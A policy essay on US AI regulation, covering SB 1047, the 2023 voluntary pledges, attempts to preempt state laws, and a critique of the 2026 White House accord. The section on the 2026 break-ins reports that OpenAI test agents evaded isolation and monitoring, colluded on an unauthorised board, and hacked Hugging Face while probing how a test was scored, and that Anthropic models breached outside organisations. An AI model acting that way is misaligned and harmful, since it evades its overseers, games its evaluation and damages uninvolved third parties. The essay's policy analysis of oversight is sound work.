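In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits, according to an analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). It would also have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

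In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, so it could miss a small, specialised model that was just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems were developing. In August, House Science Committee Democrats had published a letter objecting that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were significantly underdeveloped.

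These objections are much stronger against some parts of the bill than others. To enforce a ban on "unreasonable" risk, a court has to decide how much risk is reasonable, and there was no accepted test for that in 2024. But a company can publish a safety protocol without anyone settling that question. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) build their argument on this difference between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. Banning an ingredient is a substantive food rule, and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge.

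Casper and his co-authors listed 15 measures of this kind, such as registering models, documenting security and reporting incidents, and checked which governments had adopted them by February 2025. The European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI. The count doesn't measure how well the rules work, and most of the European duties had not yet begun to apply. Still, European legislators had found wording for nearly all of these measures while British ministers were saying it was too early to legislate.

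A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that, like SB 1047, selects developers by computing power. He may not have changed his mind about using such a threshold, because a light duty does less damage if it falls on the wrong company, but the threshold evidently didn't stop him from signing a disclosure law. SB 1047 would have taken effect at the start of 2025, so the veto delayed published safety protocols in California by about a year. SB 53 did not revive the earlier bill's shutdown requirement or its ban.

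### How companies used the pledges against SB 1047

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with China. To show that Washington was already acting, it cited the White House commitments of July 2023, Biden's executive order and several international agreements. OpenAI also wrote that it had "signed on to" the executive order, which included voluntary commitments. This was a mistake that made a promise sound like part of the law. Companies had signed the commitments three months before the order, and only the president signs an executive order.

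The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) used the pledge more directly. Its *Floor Alert* (2024), which urged Assembly members to vote no, called for a national approach and said this was why many CalChamber members had signed the White House commitments. CalChamber's (2024) veto request on behalf of a coalition of trade groups made the same connection and said the federal government was "taking action". Less than four months after the veto, Trump repealed the executive order that CalChamber had offered as proof of this. CalChamber's *2025 California Business Issues* (2025) still mentioned its members' support for the commitments while arguing against separate state rules.

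Companies and their lobbyists cited the pledges when arguing against a binding rule, but the pledges were a small part of their case. OpenAI mentioned the July 2023 commitments in one sentence of its passage on national security, and CalChamber wrote far more about liability for what other people do with a model. Wiener complained that OpenAI's letter didn't criticise a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

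Supporters of the bill cited the pledges too. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), two former OpenAI employees, pointed out in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that developers had already largely agreed to the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul. The main difference, they wrote, was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping their promises. A company that has signed can't easily call a duty unworkable after promising to do the same thing voluntarily. Senator Scott Wiener's office later said SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", and that bill became law.

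The signatories also disagreed about SB 1047. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, cautiously supported it. Signing a pledge therefore didn't commit a company to opposing the law that would have replaced it.

Newsom didn't mention the pledges in his veto message. He pointed instead to guidance that the American AI safety institute was preparing and to risk analyses by state agencies. He also agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and said it might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. His silence on the pledges doesn't prove that they had no influence, because a governor can accept a lobbyist's argument without repeating it. But the legislature had heard similar arguments and passed the bill anyway. The pledges gave the bill's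 opponents another argument but probably didn't decide the outcome.

Wiener said after the veto that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and "rarely work out well for the public", according to his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

OpenAI made a clearer attempt at substitution the following summer, while the legislature was considering SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just said it would sign the European code, and it already worked with the American testing institute. The European code has a statute behind it, but the agreement with the institute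 is voluntary, so a company could have met a legal duty in California by making a voluntary commitment to a federal agency. SB 53 doesn't contain the general exemption OpenAI wanted.

### Attempts to block state laws

Since 2025 the most serious threat to American AI laws has come from the federal government. On 1 July that year the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, Broadband Breakfast reports. In December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

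In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state AI laws wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

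EPIC may well be right about the law, but a state can back down before any court decides. Colorado passed an AI act in 2024, aimed mainly at discrimination in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before a ruling, the governor signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to give notice. EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, though they may not have been the only reason.

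In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill in Congress that would have put a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", Keith reports. Fiefia withdrew his own bill on safety protocols and incident reporting earlier in the year and plans to reintroduce it.

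Supporters of these measures mainly argue that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules and that the United States needs to stay ahead. Neither argument depends on the pledges. Their efforts to block state laws, including the suit against Colorado, also suggest that the pledges hadn't persuaded states to leave AI alone.

### Other explanations for the delay

On the day of the first White House commitments, Paul Barrett of New York University urged the administration and Congress to write a law promptly. But VentureBeat reported that senators were still planning to learn about AI that autumn, in at least nine forums on subjects from copyright to existential risk. Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, and no bill on the testing or security of frontier models was close to a vote in either chamber.

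Congress had also failed to pass general laws on data privacy and social media, and the AI pledges can't have caused those failures. Wiener cited them to explain why California had to act on its own. CalChamber acknowledged the point in its request for a veto, but insisted that AI was different because the federal government was acting.

Events in 2026 are stronger evidence that Congress, not the pledges, was the obstacle. In July, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same week, and a columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal proposal so far. The bill hadn't become law by December. Obernolte complained of "a frustratingly slow process", according to Saxena. His June draft ran to 269 pages and involved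 the work of up to eight House committees, so he and Trahan had to split it up. Since Congress didn't pass a law within five months of an actual attack, it probably wouldn't have passed one in 2023 if the White House had refused to accept voluntary pledges.

A critic could reply that 2023 was a better time to pass a law than 2026. The administration wanted one then, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for government intervention. If the pledges made Congress miss that chance, they may have delayed a law by much more than the few weeks that companies and officials spent negotiating them. Nobody can rule this out, but it would mean that Congress was ready to act in 2023 and lost interest because of the signing ceremony. That doesn't fit very well with the fact that senators had just announced a series of introductory forums.

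Competition with China is a separate explanation. Lehane told Newsom that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their competitors. He asked how the Space Race would have gone if California had hampered its aerospace industry. The argument has influenced American politicians, but it doesn't show that a country has to choose between rules and progress. By February 2025, China had fully adopted three of the 15 measures listed by Casper and his colleagues, while the United States had fully adopted one.

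Tech Monitor attributed the 2025 postponement of Britain's promised AI bill partly to a desire to align with the United States and to avoid discouraging AI companies from expanding in Britain. The bill was meant to make the testing pledges binding, so in this case the pledges were a step towards law, and other political concerns delayed it. But the pledges probably made the delay easier for ministers, who had no obvious gap to explain because AISI was still getting models to test.

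The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 while dealing with the same companies and the same fear of China. The Act was well advanced before the pledges, so its passage doesn't show whether pledges keep a legislature from starting. There is some evidence that the pledges reduced the pressure for law, but it is weak and consists mostly of lobbying letters. At most, the pledges could plausibly explain part of California's one-year delay.

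### The evidence dilemma

Even if the pledges caused little of the delay, legislators still have to decide whether waiting was a mistake. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, describes the choice as a dilemma. As the Assembly Committee quotes it, measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk, if AI capabilities suddenly leap.

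The case for waiting is that early rules tend to lock in the wrong measures. A 2023 law, for example, might have covered weapons but overlooked AI agents that break into computers. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in 2024 that policymakers should pursue "highly committal" policy only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence.

The case against waiting is that evidence of a harm may arrive only with the harm itself. During the debate over SB 1047, the trade association NetChoice (2024) called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical", because nobody had used a model of the kind it covered to cause mass casualties. That was true, but legislators couldn't tell from it how close the first case was. Casper and his co-authors compare this reasoning to the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings before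 the tenth.

They add that companies influence what evidence exists. Early in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers in their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Regulation may therefore be long delayed if a government relies on companies to provide the evidence that they need it.

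The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors want strong evidence for highly committal policy, and a duty to report break-ins isn't highly committal. They also support incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and his co-authors complain that Bommasani's group doesn't say what regulators should do about either. Casper's group also objects that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors had industry affiliations that were not originally disclosed in it. Readers should know about those affiliations, but they don't make the argument wrong.

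Developers could object that 15 process rules would be a burden and lead to stricter ones. Casper and his co-authors answer that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. The first answer works well for OpenAI and Google, but not for a smaller company that promised nothing. Casper and his co-authors are also too quick to call the burden of registering large models practically negligible, since legal duties might make companies less open with government testers.

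### When waiting is worthwhile

Waiting to legislate is worthwhile if it improves the law by more than the harm an earlier law would have prevented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law written after three years of learning would be worth 10 more to the public than a law written now. If the early law would have prevented harm of 2 in each of those years, waiting allows harm of 6 for a gain of 10, so it is worthwhile. If the harm starts at 2 and doubles every year, waiting allows harm of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14, and the government should have acted at once.

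Two further quantities can reverse either answer. An early law might prevent only a share, s, of the harm, H, that occurs during the wait. And the better law, worth an extra B, might have only a chance, c, of ever passing. Waiting is then worthwhile if

c × B > s × H

| Assumptions (all invented) | Expected gain from waiting | Harm an early law would have prevented | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm steady, better law certain | 10 | 6 | Yes |
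| Harm doubles yearly, better law certain | 10 | 14 | No |
| Harm doubles yearly, early law prevents half of it | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| Harm steady, better law has a 50% chance | 5 | 6 | No |

The last row describes the risk that a pledge replaces binding law. Even if a government is right that learning is valuable and harm is low, waiting can leave it worse off if the better law never passes, as happened in Canada.

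Another assumption in the model is that a government has to choose between an early law and a better one. If the government can pass the early law and amend it three years later, it prevents some harm in the meantime and still gets most of the 10. Colorado replaced its act within two years, so legislators can change an AI law, though they can also weaken it. Waiting makes most sense for a rule that would be expensive to reverse, such as a licensing system that companies have built factories or data centres around, and much less sense for a reporting form.

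### How fast the models improved

METR measures one kind of AI capability, though nobody has a yearly measure of the harm AI causes. Its 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. That is about 270 times as long, or eight doublings in three years.

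If harm had grown at that rate from 2 in the first year, the three-year total in the model would have been about 100, ten times the value of the better law. Nothing suggests that harm grew that fast. A longer time horizon leads to harm only if someone uses the AI model for something dangerous, or if it does something dangerous on its own. Developers also improved their safeguards over the same period, and jailbreaking some models went from taking minutes to hours.

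METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest figure is only a lower bound. A correction in March 2026 cut some recent models' values by up to 20%, or about a third of one doubling. A model that fails half the time is also much less useful than a person who finishes the job. Still, a legislator in 2023 who assumed that the risk would stay the same for three years had picked the least likely of the available assumptions. Fiefia's remark about three years seems fair on these figures.

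### The break-ins of 2026

The incidents of 2026 are the best-documented harm during the wait for binding rules. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored rather than steal the answers. If that's right, a fairly ordinary attempt to do well on a test led to a crime against an uninvolved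 company.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and the package ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

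These break-ins were serious for the organisations involved, but nobody has reported deaths or damage on the scale that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. They matter more as a warning, because the developers lost control of their own agents without intending any attack, and OpenAI did not notice until the victim had gone public.

### Whether a rule would have prevented them

| Rule | Status when the Hugging Face attack began | Most relevant duty | Would it have prevented the attack? |
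|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, without fines until August | Assess and reduce systemic risks | It didn't |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework | It didn't |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Outside audits and a shutdown capability | Perhaps, if auditors had examined the test environment |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced ten days after the attack ended | Independent assessment of the largest developers | Perhaps, for the same reason |
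| AI Kill Switch Act | Not introduced until later in July | A shutdown capability | Probably not |

The first two rows count against the deferral argument, because binding rules existed and the attack happened anyway. Supporters of earlier law can reply that these rules were new and that the European one did not yet carry penalties. Some European duties may also not have applied, depending on which model the agents used, because they concern models on the European market.

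SB 53 was also weaker than the draft that the Assembly Committee analysed in July 2025, which would have required developers to report a loss of control that damaged someone's property. The final law covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI might still have had to report agents that deceived it to get around its monitoring, but only if their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So although California had a reporting law in July 2026, it isn't clear that the law covered the most important incident of the year.

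A power to shut down a model wouldn't have helped much, although both SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act include one. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act as requiring certain developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any moment on 11 July, but it didn't know that it needed to until a week after the attack had ended.

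Outside inspection is more promising. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would face annual audits, and the very largest would need continuing assessment by licensed organisations. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the conservative newsletter Amuse on X, notes that this assessment would cover models used inside the company. A good assessor might have asked how OpenAI kept 1,200 agents apart and whether anyone had tried to get past the barriers, but one who only read the company's safety framework would have missed the problem. The bill's emergency powers would have come too late, since they require an imminent catastrophe. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps earlier.

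Earlier reporting might also have worked, without any inspector. Anthropic's first break-ins happened in April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 proposed a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents. If Anthropic had known about the break-ins and had been required to report them that quickly, OpenAI could have learned in May that agents in hacking tests were reaching real computers, leaving it two months to check its own barriers. But if Anthropic discovered the break-ins only in July, a reporting duty alone would have changed nothing, and the useful rule would have been one requiring developers to monitor what their agents connected to during a test.

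## Drafting a pledge that leads to law, tested on the 2026 White House accord

In September 2026 the White House obtained new voluntary commitments from six AI companies. Officials who draft such a pledge must decide how specific to make it, when it ends, who reports on it and checks it, and what happens if companies don't keep it. Earlier pledges in AI and other fields provide some evidence on each choice.

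### Exact acts or broad aims

Outsiders can easily check an exact promise, and the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks got five companies to publish theirs in the month they were due. But officials can only request exact promises about acts they foresee, and in 2023 nobody asked companies to promise to stop test agents from breaking into other companies' computers. A broad promise to manage risks effectively covers such surprises, but outsiders can rarely show that a company has broken it.

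Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state both its goal and the evidence that would show completion. For model weights, the goal might be to prevent theft. The evidence might be a yearly letter in which an outside security firm states how many employees can copy the weights and confirms that the company logs every copy. The goal would still apply if thieves found a new method.

Wang and colleagues also recommend targeting commitments at particular companies or at one layer of the supply chain. The White House asked Palantir to protect frontier model weights, though as far as the researchers knew, Palantir had none. Tailored promises take longer to negotiate, and each company will bargain for a softer version. Officials can limit this by giving every company in a layer the same text.

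### Public reports and independent checkers

Their last recommendation is that the public should be able to verify a pledge. For example, six months after signing, each company could publish a report listing what it did for each commitment. The report would be especially useful if it showed what the company changed because of the pledge.

The G7 countries have tried something similar. In October 2023 they agreed the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct that recommends eleven actions to developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a questionnaire in which developers describe how they follow the code. The questions cover seven subjects, including risk assessment, security and incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Thirteen companies promised at the launch to take part. The OECD's first analysis, in September 2025,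 covered reports from 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

It is hard to say whether 20 is a good result, because companies don't sign the Hiroshima code and so nobody has a list of those that should have reported. The Seoul pledge has a list of signatories, which is why outsiders could count the missing frameworks. Common questions make companies easier to compare, but the OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true. A government could make the questionnaire more useful by having the signatories of its own pledge promise to complete it every year.

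An independent checker can examine things a company shouldn't publish, such as the records of who has copied its model weights. But the company usually chooses and pays the checker. American accounting had the same problem when Enron collapsed in 2001, after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor and created a public board to inspect auditors. Companies can pledge to have independent directors hire their AI auditors, but inspecting those auditors takes public authority. California has made a start with new laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

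### Expiry dates, triggers and legal defaults

The 2023 White House commitments last until regulations covering substantially the same issues take effect, which may never happen. A fixed expiry date would force the government to decide whether to renew the pledge or replace it. But if the date fell during a change of government, the pledge might lapse with nothing in its place. Even without an expiry date, only some of the sixteen signatories said explicitly before Trump returned to office that they would keep their promises to Biden, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. A review date is safer because it requires officials to publish a decision and their reasons while the promises remain in place.

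A government can also name an event that will lead it to propose a law, as the European Commission did when it threatened to legislate if carmakers missed their emissions target. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises after they sign. If the 2023 text had named any break-in by a company's models into somebody else's systems, the Hugging Face attack would have met that condition in July 2026. However, such a trigger also gives companies a reason to hide the event, and it can't ensure that the proposed law passes. The FRONTIER Act was proposed without a trigger, and Congress still hadn't passed it by December.

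With a legal default, the legislature starts by passing a rule that takes effect on a set date unless companies or regulators have done something better by then. In 1984 Congress doubted that the Environmental Protection Agency would write standards for treating hazardous waste on time, so it passed a law that would ban untreated waste from landfills after certain dates if the agency had issued no standards. The agency finished the last scheduled set in May 1990, just in time. With a default like this, Canada might not have been left with its voluntary code after the bill behind it lapsed.

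The default has to take effect without anyone's further approval. In 2013 the British Parliament passed a provision under which newspapers outside an approved self-regulator could be made to pay their opponents' legal costs even if they won in court. The provision needed ministers to bring it into force, which they never did, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

The main objection to a legal default is that a legislature has to pass it, and the White House turned to pledges in 2023 partly because Congress wasn't ready to pass anything. A crude default could also do harm, for instance by blocking a harmless model because its developer filed a form late. A government that can't get a law passed can still use defaults it controls, such as refusing to buy models from any company that misses a deadline.

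### What the six companies signed

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. It consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Each company promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

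1. **Internal controls** that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses whether the controls work.
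4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** that oversees the teams and auditors, receives their reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The wording on hacking follows disclosures by three signatories, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which each reported a model reaching beyond its test environment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

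The accord specifies fairly exactly who should do the checking but is vague about the standard they should apply. Anyone can verify that a board committee exists, but the text gives no way to measure whether controls are "robust". The National Law Review points out that the accord also contains no penalties, supervising agency, qualifications for auditors or duty to publish their results. It doesn't specify what a board should do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

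The same four promises also suit some signatories better than others. Nvidia and Meta have let anyone download some of their leading models. A company can monitor a model that runs on its own computers, but it mostly can't monitor downloaded copies. A better-targeted text would have had these companies promise more checks before release.

The accord has no expiry date, trigger or legal default. The signatories agreed only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This wording doesn't commit the administration to studying or proposing a law, and is weaker than Biden's 2023 statement that new laws were necessary.

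### The dates added in December

On 3 December the companies met the leaders of the White House's task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The White House then published dates for parts of the accord, some firmer than others. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes its statement.

| Date | What the companies are to do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "Agreed", in Reuters' words |
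| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "Agreed", in Reuters' words |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | "Committed", in the White House's words |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | "Will aim to", in the White House's words |

Other reports leave out these differences. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) describes firm deadlines throughout, while Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, applies "will aim" to all the measures. The White House's quoted words support neither version. A company can say it tried if its board committee hasn't met by the end of January, but it can't use that excuse for lacking minimum standards.

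Both reports add that the companies will prepare roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by 31 December. Faisal also notes that there is no date for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on the last day of the year, before the auditor had examined anything. The order of the dates is also odd, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably check companies against.

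Even so, the White House set these dates about nine weeks after the signing, whereas most of the 2023 commitments never got dates. But some of the work may already have been finished. OpenAI, for example, had a board committee on safety in 2024. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* said the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had already promised them. The first reports should therefore state what each company had in place before 29 September.

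The four layers also leave out incident reporting, though the accord would have been a natural place to set a deadline for it. The task force has asked developers for incident reports separately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

### The government's own review of new models

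The accord came almost four months after Trump's June order on testing models for dangerous cyber capabilities. Under the framework in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can give the government early access to models, ask whether a model under development is covered, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early.

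Access can last "up to" 30 days, so a developer that offers two days still complies with the framework. The period comes before release to the trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, three times the final limit, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

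Government testers examine what a nearly finished model can do in cyberattacks under the order, while the accord has a company's own auditor examine whether the company keeps its models under control, including during training and for biological and chemical risks. Government testers could find that a model is very good at breaking into networks and still not know whether the developer would notice if it broke into one during training. An auditor might know that but have no authority to delay the release.

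The accord is better suited to preventing another Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test, while the June order is better suited to finding out what criminals could do with a new model. Both are voluntary, so a company can take part in one and neglect the other.

Neither the order nor the accord gives the public much to read, since the order's benchmark is classified and the accord doesn't require companies to publish audits. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy of the government's framework. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" and that Congress had to act, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

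### The accord beside the 2023 text

| Commitment in 2023 | Nearest part of the 2026 accord | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Monitoring of models and an outside audit of controls | Covers training, but doesn't mention red-teaming |
| Information sharing | Regular meetings on standards | Companies share with each other, not with government |
| Security of model weights | None | – |
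| Outside reporting of flaws | None | – |
| Marking AI content | None | – |
| Public reports | Reports to the board committee | Private instead of public |
| Research on societal risks | An internal team | Checks controls; nothing on bias, privacy or children |
| Society's greatest challenges | None | – |
| None | Independent board committee | New |

The accord is much narrower than the 2023 pledges, but stronger on supervision inside a company. In 2023 no signatory promised that an outsider would check its controls or that independent directors would see the results. The accord's first layer also refers to a company's "models" in general, while the July 2023 text referred only to models more powerful than the frontier at the time.

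The most serious omission is the security of model weights. When Wang and colleagues scored the companies, they found less published about this than about any other commitment. An auditor would be most useful here because the public can't see the evidence. Adding one phrase to the first layer would have included weight security in the audit.

The accord leaves the older promises in place. Five of the six companies, all but xAI, signed the 2023 commitments, which nobody has withdrawn, and all six signed the Seoul pledge. A company that keeps its audits private may therefore comply with the accord and still owe the public a report under its earlier promises. But officials and journalists will probably judge companies by the newest text, so the public reporting promised in 2023 could fade without anyone deciding to end it.

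### Approval and criticism

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord a valuable building block for regulating AI. It likes the accord's flexibility and thinks audits could reveal flaws in a company's procedures before they cause harm. If something goes wrong, the audits could help a court tell a reckless developer from a careful one that had an accident. It also expects the Federal Trade Commission could punish broken promises, though a word like "robust" would make a deception case difficult.

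Cato's approval is qualified because a new developer could reach the frontier without having signed, and smaller companies had no say in standards that may eventually bind them. It worries more that nobody has defined the government's powers. Officials could decide that a company's controls weren't robust enough and respond with export controls, as they did with Anthropic's models, without having to meet any published test. Giving a supervising agency written powers would address both this objection and the opposite one, that nobody can enforce the accord.

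Cato counts it as a strength that companies can choose their own auditors without a government licence, because this avoids a slow licensing system. The National Law Review, however, regards the lack of standards for auditors' independence as part of the accord's main weakness. The two positions could be combined by letting a company choose freely among auditors who meet a published standard and have no other business with it.

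Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told AP that only liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks. Regular meetings on standards might reduce that competition a little, but they could also expose the companies to antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed such suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

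The best argument for the accord as an interim measure is that Congress could turn it into law without much redesign. The FRONTIER Act contains many of the same elements, including internal risk management and outside evaluation, so companies that build these now would have less to change when a law took effect. The first audits would also show lawmakers what information auditors need. But the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Because its text contains no trigger or default, the accord could just as easily become a substitute for law.

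### What to check in February 2027

All four dates will have passed by 1 February. The first things to check are who each company's auditor is, who hired it, and what it is allowed to examine. An auditor that can inspect training records and question staff is much more useful than one that reads policies and interviews managers. A company can meet the deadline by announcing that it has hired an auditor, but if it won't name the firm, outsiders can't judge the firm's independence.

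The minimum standards are the next documents to read, if the companies publish them. A useful standard would be specific enough for an auditor to tell whether a company had broken it. For example, it might require a company to detect within an hour any test agent that connects to an outside computer. If the standards only require "appropriate" monitoring, auditors will have little to check. It would also help to know whether the six companies adopted the same minimum or each wrote its own.

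A missed date would also be informative, mainly because of how officials respond. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson is investigating AI companies and is a vice chair of the task force, so companies have some reason to avoid displeasing him. If a company is late and nobody in government mentions it, other companies will probably take the later dates less seriously.

The task force has 120 days to report, or until about 1 February if counted from Trump's announcement on 4 October. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), its mandate includes recommendations on the federal government's role in regulating AI. The task force could supply much of what the accord lacks by recommending that Congress make the four layers compulsory, and it could name a date or an event after which the administration would support a bill.

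Bills from the 119th Congress lapse on 3 January 2027, so someone will have to introduce the FRONTIER Act again. Readers can then check whether the six companies' lobbyists cite the accord as a reason for Congress to wait, as the California Chamber of Commerce cited the 2023 commitments against SB 1047, or whether the companies ask Congress to require every developer to do what the six have already promised.
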